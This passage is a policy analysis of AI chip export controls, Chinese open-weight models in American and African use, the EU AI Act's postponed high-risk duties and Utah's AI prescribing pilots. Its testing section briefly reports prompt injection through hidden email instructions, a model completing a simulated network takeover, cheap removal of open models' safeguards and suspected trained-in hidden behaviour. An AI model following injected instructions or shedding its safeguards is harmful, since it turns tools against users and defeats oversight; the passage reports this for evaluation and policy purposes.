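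| 200,000, divided equally | 100,000 | 90 days | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000, divided equally | 50,000 | 180 days | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 100,000, all for training | 100,000 | 90 days | 0 | None until the run ends |
| 100,000, all for inference | 0 | No new model | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the country keeps an equal division, it gets the same model 90 days later. But it has half as many agents for as long as the control lasts, and it does not recover the lost work later. In the terms Comin and Mestieri use for older technologies, slower training is like a longer adoption lag, and fewer agents mean a lower intensity of use. On Ding's account, the country would lose more from the missing agents than from the delay.

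The last two rows show that a control on total supply lets the government it is meant to restrain choose what to give up. A government set on reaching the frontier could keep its training on schedule by cutting services to hospitals and factories.

If a limit on very large training runs instead let the country keep all 200,000 chips but use no more than 50,000 for one run, training would again take 180 days. The remaining 150,000 chips could run 1.5 million agents, more than before the limit. Controls on total chip supply therefore mainly affect adoption, while controls on very large training runs affect the development of frontier models.

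In practice, laboratories train one model after another, so delays add up. Four runs in a row would take 720 days instead of 360. Large clusters lose some time to communication between chips, so halving a cluster slightly less than doubles the length of a run. Better software can also let each chip do more. Chan describes Chinese models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, or that store numbers less precisely to save memory. If such methods doubled the number of agents each chip could run, the country could again run a million agents.

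The distinction between training and inference has also blurred. Reasoning models give better answers when they compute for longer, and developers train them partly by having them attempt many problems, which is a form of inference. A country with few chips for inference may therefore also find it harder to improve its next model.

### The effects so far

Researchers on both sides of the debate over the controls agree that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories. Chan lists the other ways these laboratories have stayed close behind American ones, including using smuggled chips, using overseas data centres and training on the outputs of American models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers bring computers with Nvidia chips into China.

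Overseas data centres seem especially important. Chinese developers at an AI conference in Shanghai in July said that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips, which laboratories accessed through partners abroad, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). They also said that chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that they had to spend engineering time adapting their models to Huawei's chips.

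The November rule could therefore hurt Chinese laboratories more than earlier rules did, though it is too recent to have had a visible effect on their releases. A laboratory that lost half its chips would need about twice as long for each training run. But laboratories may get licences, find chips elsewhere or make their training more efficient.

Lower spending, instead of export controls, could explain slow progress at Chinese laboratories. Chan told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much in a year as Alibaba. Even without export controls, Chinese laboratories would probably have fewer chips than their American competitors.

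Chinese chipmakers have gained much of their home market. Hao Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that their share of AI chips rose from under 10 percent before the 2022 controls to nearly 50 percent three years later. Chan cites a market research firm's figure of 41 percent for 2025, with about half of those sales coming from Huawei. Critics cite this growth as evidence that the controls backfired.

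Blocking imports raises domestic chipmakers' market share even if they produce no more chips. If a market buys 90 foreign chips and 10 domestic ones, and an embargo cuts the foreign chips to 10, the domestic share rises from 10 to 50 percent while total supply falls by 80 percent. Production figures are therefore better evidence of growth. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. Chinese factories aimed to increase advanced chip output about fivefold within one to two years, although restrictions on chipmaking machines reduce their yields and raise their costs.

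Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking many of them. Its newest system joins as many as 8,192 chips, which Graylin and colleagues consider an expensive but workable way to speed up training. Linking chips does much less to lower the cost of each answer a model gives. If they are right, China may recover its training capacity before it can make inference cheap, and the controls could slow adoption for longer than they slow frontier development. Yet the chip shortage has done little to stop chatbots from spreading in China. It may matter more for agents, which use far more computing power.

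### Arguments for and against the controls

When reports describe China adapting to the controls, supporters reply that Huawei's lag and the work of rewriting software are what the controls were meant to produce. According to congressional projections, China will make its first domestic equivalent of the H200 in 2028, about four years after the original. People who expect AI to speed up AI research have reason to value even a shorter delay. A larger lead could also give American developers time to test a model without fear that a Chinese competitor will overtake them, but they would have to choose to use it for testing.

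Critics say that successful workarounds last, while American policy can change within months, as H200 sales showed. A Chinese company that has moved its software to Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia. Chen says DeepSeek did not train its V4 model on Nvidia hardware. If so, the model would be an exception to the reliance on foreign chips that Graylin and colleagues found. He also asks what would happen to American influence if DeepSeek and Huawei built a joint system of chips and models and exported it to poorer countries, where the United States wants to sell its own.

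The military argument for chip controls is strongest for uses that need a lot of computing power. A weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips to run a finished model, and China can make those itself. Broad controls cannot stop a determined government from supplying its army first, but they can make large military projects slower and more expensive, particularly those that need a new frontier model.

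Several people in China told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners on safety. They have an interest in making this argument, since they want more chips. The same laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, so they might well spend extra computing power on training or paying customers instead. Still, testing a model seriously takes computing power, and a company with too little will be tempted to test less.

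Chan concludes that controls work best when governments use them selectively, and he would put more effort into strengthening AI at home. Graylin and colleagues think further tightening will achieve less because Chinese companies have adapted to the chip shortage. The available evidence fits these judgements better than claims that the controls have failed or can stop China's progress. There is little evidence about how the controls affect Chinese productivity, which matters most in Ding's account.

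### Which measures on compute make AI safer

None of the American chip rules includes a test of whether a model is safe. A government that wanted to use computing power to reduce danger, and not just to weaken a rival, could choose among several tools that differ greatly in how much they hinder adoption.

The least burdensome option is to require developers to report very large training runs before they begin. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations and the safety tests that followed, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Reporting fits the frontier-focused view best, because it gives officials notice of a new and possibly dangerous model. It is also reasonable if advantage comes from adoption, since hardly any hospital or factory trains a model on that scale. Its weakness is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Better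 methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation, and training on another model's outputs saves even more, so officials would have to lower the threshold over time or add tests of what models can do.

Checks on data centres can find training runs that developers don't report. An operator knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and a customer that uses 50,000 linked chips for three months is probably training a large model. The November rule already requires operators to investigate their customers, but mainly to find out where their parent companies are based. A Chinese hospital group renting 1,000 chips to read scans could need a licence, while a criminal group renting 500 chips through a company in a permitted country would not.

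A safety rule would depend more on what the customer is doing. The exemption for recommender systems shows that the Bureau will distinguish between uses, and it could exempt medical imaging or factory scheduling in the same way. Operators would need a way to confirm the use without reading customers' data, such as checking the pattern of traffic between chips, which differs between a large training run and thousands of separate tasks. Smaller attacks would often look like ordinary inference, so these checks are better at detecting frontier training than misuse.

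One proposed way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a message that only that chip can answer, then time the reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Nvidia already plans to require cloud companies abroad that specialise in renting out AI chips to install software that can track the chips for American audits. Knowing where large clusters of chips are could later help governments verify an international agreement.

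Location checks cannot identify who is using a chip remotely, so they need customer checks alongside them. Location checks could help a strategy centred on diffusion by replacing some denials of access. If the Bureau could see when chips left a Malaysian data centre, it would have less reason to make every buyer in Malaysia apply for a licence, and more clinics and small companies there could get computing power.

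Broad denial of chips is the hardest measure to justify on safety grounds under either theory. If frontier models determine which country leads, a rival government can protect its largest training runs by taking chips from other users. If adoption determines it, denial does serious economic harm by reducing the number of agents that work in the rival's factories and offices. Having fewer agents reduces some dangers of careless use, but a small group of attackers needs few chips and would be barely affected. Denial also weakens the other measures, because American officials can require location checks on Nvidia's chips and inspect the accounts of companies that rent them out, but have no such power over a Huawei cluster in China.

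## Chinese open-weight models in American firms and African markets

American officials can hold up a shipment of chips, but they have no similar power over open-weight models, which anyone can copy. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, partly to win users abroad, and China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A company that publishes its models' weights to win users gives up most of its control over what those users do with them.

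### Three American companies

In April 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China began asking American companies about their use of Chinese models. They published the results in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. The two Republican chairmen concluded that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. The three companies provide examples of this use but are too few to establish how widespread it is.

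Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned of the connection only after an independent developer identified the base model.

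Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures miss their use entirely.

Price is a large part of the appeal. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. Costs may differ for customer support, but a gap of that size would matter to any company with 80,000 exchanges a day.

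The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's evidence partly weakens the comparison. The company estimated it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. The chairmen argue more convincingly that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside another product, as Anysphere did.

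### Visits and downloads

The best evidence on ordinary users outside the United States comes from web traffic. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a RAND study, tracks monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services from April 2024 to August 2025. It uses data from Similarweb, which estimates traffic from a sample of devices.

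Visits rose from about 2.4 billion to 8.2 billion a month over that period. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese services' share of visits jumped from 3 to 13 percent in two months. By August it had fallen to about 7 percent. Chinese services took more than a tenth of visits in 30 countries and more than a fifth in 11, mostly developing countries and those with close ties to China.

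Wang and Siler-Evans found that prices, language support and diplomacy explained little of the American lead. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most visitors use free versions. They think a head start and better models are likelier reasons. That is more consistent with Anthropic's claim that model quality drives adoption than with a strict separation between inventing and using.

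Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It puts DeepSeek's use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Microsoft has few usage records from China and Russia. American services face restrictions in several of these countries, so a high share there is weak evidence of what people would choose if every service were available. Microsoft attributes the higher use in Africa to DeepSeek's free chatbot, which requires no credit card, and to promotion by partners such as Huawei.

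Web traffic data doesn't count downloaded models, phone apps or software that calls a model directly. The Atlantic Council reports that by late 2025 Chinese models accounted for more than 45 percent of downloads among leading open models on Hugging Face. Munga reports that Qwen now has more than 150,000 derivatives there, compared with 83,000 for Google's models. Download and derivative counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because one company may download the same file many times and many derivatives probably have no users. Still, together with the web traffic data, they suggest that the public mostly visits American chatbots while developers increasingly build on Chinese models.

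The second group matters more for safety than its size suggests. A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for misuse and block accounts, but it can't do either when a copy of the model runs on somebody else's server.

### Why African developers choose them

The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. According to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), he adapted the model with about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. Simons estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and the $1 million estimate is his own, but even if it is ten times too high, the saving would determine whether a small company could exist.

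In Nigeria, the insurance technology company Curacel uses Z.ai's GLM models alongside Western ones. It found the results comparable and the cost lower for high-volume work such as extracting data and answering customers. Thousands of African developers have turned to Chinese models in the past year, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa*.

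Munga argues, from Hugging Face data and the experience of individual developers, that these developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not out of loyalty to China. Her example is Sunflower, a Ugandan language model that gives farmers weather and crop advice. Its developer, Ernest Mwebaze, a former research scientist at Google, tested American and Chinese models and picked Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise. Sunflower now covers more than 30 of those languages. Mwebaze has used Gemma, Google's open-weight model, for newer work. Its smaller versions cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run, fit on a phone and can learn speech as well as text, which helps where many people cannot read. One developer's switch is thin evidence, but it counts against the idea that early users get locked in.

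African developers also have a political reason to prefer a model they can download and keep. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, praises AI that runs on a worker's phone and "cannot be turned off by a directive in Washington". He published this on 30 June, less than three weeks after the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models.

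A Kenyan company can keep using a Qwen model it has downloaded, but it has no say in whether Alibaba publishes the next one. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* points out that developers alone decide which parts of a model to share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, said he met scepticism when he asked for access to models.

### From Alibaba's release to Airbnb's help desk

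Airbnb's assistant is a convenient model to follow, because the company has told investigators where it runs and what it does.

Before publishing Qwen, Alibaba could test it, train it to refuse dangerous requests, choose a licence, or withhold the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it withheld the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security companies tested the model in the meantime and that Z.ai then published it under a permissive licence. A government with authority over the developer can also require tests or forbid publication at this stage, but once the model is published, neither the government nor the developer can recall it.

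Hugging Face, an American company, could remove Qwen from its site, either by choice or on the US government's orders. That would make Qwen harder for new users to get but would not affect existing copies, which anyone may repost elsewhere. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. The US government's own testers downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face.

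**Modification.** Airbnb adapted Qwen for its business. Someone with bad intentions could use similar techniques to remove a model's safeguards. The House chairmen estimate that doing this to Z.ai's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Only the person modifying the model has control at this stage. A government can require companies to disclose which model they started from, and the chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that honest companies would fill in, listing the models inside a product and their origins.

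**Hosting.** Airbnb's copy runs on American servers, so Alibaba cannot read the conversations or switch the assistant off. But the owner of the servers can close a customer's account, which gives it real control over the use of large models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and, at one byte each, needs 320 gigabytes of memory. That is far more than an ordinary laptop has, so most people would have to rent servers to run it. This control weakens as small models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by an American research group, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

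Airbnb decides whether its assistant may issue a refund or only draft a reply, who reviews its mistakes and how long to keep the logs. The developer of a closed model would do some of the monitoring. An organisation that uses a downloaded model has to handle access, logging, testing and enforcement alone, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. If Alibaba finds a flaw in its model, it can publish a better version but cannot install it for Airbnb. Airbnb has engineers to do this work, but a legal start-up in Nairobi may not.

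Regulators have power over how companies deploy a model even when the model is foreign. A consumer protection agency can hold Airbnb responsible for what its assistant tells guests, whether the model came from Hangzhou or California. Inspectors also benefit when a model is downloaded, because test results stay valid until whoever runs the model changes it.

None of this applies to an attacker who runs a private copy of the model. Only controls put in place before release are effective against that attacker, so it matters how soon an open-weight model with a given ability appears.

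### How many months a restriction buys

Researchers estimate the delay by matching an open-weight model to an earlier closed model with about the same test score and comparing their release dates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so Kimi trailed by at least five months. Across the leading open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months.

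The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, tends to find longer delays. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI's most recent estimate for hacking alone is Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The newest British result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

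| Source and date | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General (average) | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 5 months |

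The estimates vary partly because they use different tests. On a well-known public software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78 percent. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimates may be more accurate for unfamiliar work. AISI estimated that the delay for hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It has since shortened, and AISI now thinks it has broadly held.

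If a developer finishes a dangerous model in April and gives access only to selected partners, anyone could download an equivalent between August and November, assuming a delay of four to seven months. Something similar happened in 2026. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

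So restricting a closed model gives defenders roughly half a year to repair their systems. They could get somewhat longer if the restriction also keeps Chinese laboratories from training on the model's outputs, but I would not count on much more than that. A restriction accomplishes little without a plan for using those months.

### What official testers found

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the most detailed official safety test of a recent Chinese open-weight model. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and tested two kinds of safety, with mixed results.

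One question is whether outsiders can turn the model against its user. An agent that reads email may open a message containing hidden instructions, and a poorly defended model will follow them. No publicly known attack of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted attacks CAISI tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American models. This is the more useful result for a company like Airbnb, which has good reason to keep that resistance in place.

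The other question is whether the model helps people do harm. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused CAISI's technical tasks in building cyberattack tools. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but considerably more often than American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, which fairly compares what users get but may exaggerate the difference between the models themselves. CAISI treats the refusal results as a minimum estimate of the danger, since anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals.

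British and American testers then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks its cyber capabilities above GLM-5.2's and well below those of the newest closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a full takeover of a small, weakly defended simulated company network.

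The House chairmen worry instead that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests do not detect. None of CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 looked for hidden behaviour that a developer might have trained in on purpose, so the results neither confirm this suspicion nor rule it out. Better methods for finding such behaviour would be useful for models from any country.

### Bans, American alternatives and poorer countries

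*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made twelve recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, test the models systematically, and build up American open-weight models. Some government departments already ban Chinese models, but private companies may use them, according to CNBC, quoted by Slashdot. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost.

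A narrow federal ban is defensible as a precaution, because a foreign state would gain most from a model's hidden behaviour in government systems, and agencies can afford alternatives. But the ban would do very little about misuse. The chairmen cite reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, and no American procurement rule would have prevented that.

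A ban across the private sector would be harder to justify on Ding's theory, since the productivity gain from Airbnb's use of a free model goes to the United States. The chairmen care more about who supplies the technology. They believe state-supported companies are deliberately selling below cost to create dependence and then raise the price. They note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Stanford HAI, a university institute, is uncertain whether these companies' business strategies are viable in the long term, which could mean higher prices or fewer free models.

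The opposite argument applies to poorer countries. A Ugandan farmer who gets advice in her own language gains little from a contest between suppliers except a better and cheaper model. Munga thinks the United States could win many of these developers by offering competitive products. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The chairmen also want American open-weight models. According to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the inquiry examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

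This unusual agreement leaves out the danger of misuse. An American open-weight model would ease the worry about dependence on Beijing, but a criminal could strip its safeguards as easily as a Chinese model's. The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models so far does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If Washington funds open-weight models, it could require a test for dangerous abilities as a condition. Most of what JibuDocs, Sunflower or Airbnb's help desk needs is unrelated to writing cyberattack tools, so a developer might withhold the most dangerous models and still serve nearly all of these users.

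### Limits that Beijing has considered

Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee, whose chairmen also object to Beijing spreading its models, mentions this as a commercial risk because companies that rely on free Chinese models could lose access to new ones.

Existing users would lose less than the word "dependence" implies. Airbnb could keep running the Qwen models it already has, and would fall behind only as better models appeared elsewhere. African developers would probably lose more, because they have less money for closed alternatives.

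A Chinese limit on publishing weights could do more for safety than any American ban, because it would apply before release. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best weights, the half-year delay would lengthen until someone else published comparable ones. But Beijing might impose the limit for commercial or military reasons and choose which models to restrict by their value to China rather than the harm they could do. The limit would also not affect weights already in circulation, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

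## Europe's postponed duties for high-risk AI and Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator can set conditions for a hospital or employer that uses an open-weight model, even though it cannot recall the model itself. The European Union's AI Act sets such conditions for a long list of sensitive uses, but lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, days before many were due to apply. Utah works on a much smaller scale, negotiating agreements with individual companies. One agreement lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments.

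### Who must do what under the AI Act

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025), the Act's duties for AI systems depend on how risky the use is, while its duties for general-purpose models depend on what the model can do. If a software company builds a tool for sorting job applications on one of OpenAI's models and a supermarket chain buys it, OpenAI has duties as the model's developer, the software company as the developer of a high-risk system, and the supermarket chain as that system's deployer.

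The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission accepted the code as adequate in August 2025, according to the law firm Arendt.

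High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The developer of a hiring tool must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, and design the tool to keep logs and allow human oversight. A supermarket that uses the tool must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone with the right training, keep the logs and report serious incidents.

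The table compares the original and current dates, based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

| Duty | Who bears it | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | Developers and deployers | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2025 | Unchanged; older models have until August 2027 |
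| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content | Developers and deployers | August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring | Developers and deployers | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Developers and deployers | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images of children or of people who did not consent | Developers and deployers | None | December 2026 |

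### A postponement six days before the deadline

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. According to the law firm CMS, the duties were delayed because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. These were real obstacles. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard the developer of a hiring tool cannot easily tell what test result an inspector would accept.

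The Commission had proposed starting the duties 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in force. According to the consultancy Software Improvement Group, lawmakers dropped that mechanism and kept only the fixed dates. Companies can plan around these dates, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, industry can make the same argument for another delay.

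Other changes tightened some rules and loosened others. Lawmakers added the ban on AI-generated sexual images and made it easier to process sensitive personal data when checking a system for bias. They also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and into the EU's machinery rules because the two could overlap, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The National Law Review warns companies not to read the law as a broad pause on AI regulation.

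Even if the reasons for the delay are sound, there are good objections to it. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool can still sue under discrimination law, but may have little evidence without the logs and documentation the Act requires. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. Parliament adopted the final text only on 16 June, by which time a careful company had probably paid for most of its compliance work, while a competitor that gambled on a postponement had saved the money.

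Some effects will outlast the delay because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must still comply by 2030. The delay gives vendors 16 more months to sell hiring tools that may never have to comply. The exemption also gives them a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would make a tool safer.

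### The duties for frontier developers remain

Lawmakers kept the duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The Omnibus also expanded the office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

So the EU kept the part of its law that suits a frontier-focused strategy and postponed the part that matters most if countries compete on adoption. This is consistent with the prediction that competition on adoption weakens the rules it makes more important. The wish to help companies use AI probably played some part, since the Omnibus also gives them more access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test AI under supervision. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* describes these measures as support for innovation.

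But the postponed duties would have been harder to start on time in any case. One office can supervise the few frontier developers, but the high-risk duties need inspectors in 27 countries. Those duties also fall on European employers, banks and manufacturers, which can lobby their own governments, whereas most frontier developers are American or Chinese. For the same reasons, any country may find it easy to postpone rules for adoption, whether or not it thinks it is in a race.

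Whether Europe's frontier duties protect people elsewhere is disputed. One argument is that they may do little for other countries, because a developer could sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only to Europeans. The opposing argument is that the code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument is stronger for testing and for safeguards built in before release. If that argument is right, countries with few regulators of their own would gain most.

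### Rules in twenty countries without a frontier developer

Most governments are in a position like Europe's, with many users of AI and no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty of them, counting the EU as one. It looks for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. None outside the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

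Binding duties mostly fall on deployers, buyers, online platforms and firms that regulators already supervised for other reasons. Four in five of the public bodies involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern, and much of the governance relies on sector-specific rules. On a diffusion-centred view, this is a reasonable place to start because, for example, a bank supervisor already knows how banks make loans and can ask what changes when a model helps decide them.

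But inherited rules apply only where the old regulator had authority. Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions concern a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. That may be tolerable for a biased hiring tool, whose developer can correct it, but much less so for a model that can attack a power grid.

Anton Leicht argues that countries competing on adoption rather than frontier models should concentrate on how organisations deploy AI, because they have little leverage over frontier developers. He also expects them to bear AI's disruption while capturing few of its gains. Ding's theory implies much better prospects for them. The two accounts differ on who benefits from AI, but both give these governments reason to become good at supervising its use.

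### An AI system that prescribes

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product for up to a year, with at most two one-year extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the main purpose as gathering evidence on whether the rule should change. If regulators in Utah are late, patients see a doctor as before, whereas when European regulators were late, employers could go on using hiring tools without the new duties.

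Nolla Health, a New York company, received permission for its acne app in October 2026. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The app can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Children, pregnant women and people with severe acne are excluded.

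Physicians' control loosens in three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews only a sample. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) report weekly samples, but the state and the company describe a 10 percent sample each month, plus a review of every reported side effect.

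To move up a stage, the app must match physicians' judgement in at least 95 percent of cases, cause no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). If a patient suffers severe harm, the company must report it within 24 hours and physicians go back to checking everything. A physician's name is on every prescription, and the company must insure itself against the AI's mistakes or set aside its own money to cover them. Whoever has to pay for an accident, the company or its insurer, therefore has a reason to look for faults beforehand, as early boiler insurers did.

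A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app might be a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's earlier pilot for repeat prescriptions. Without federal review, most of the evidence that the app is safe has to come from the state's staged pilot and the company's tests.

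### What the earlier pilot found

The earlier pilot, run by Doctronic, covers renewals of 191 common medicines. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, agreement rose to 97 percent. Physicians thought 31 percent of the cases the AI passed to them did not need their review, which is a safer kind of mistake than wrongly recommending a renewal.

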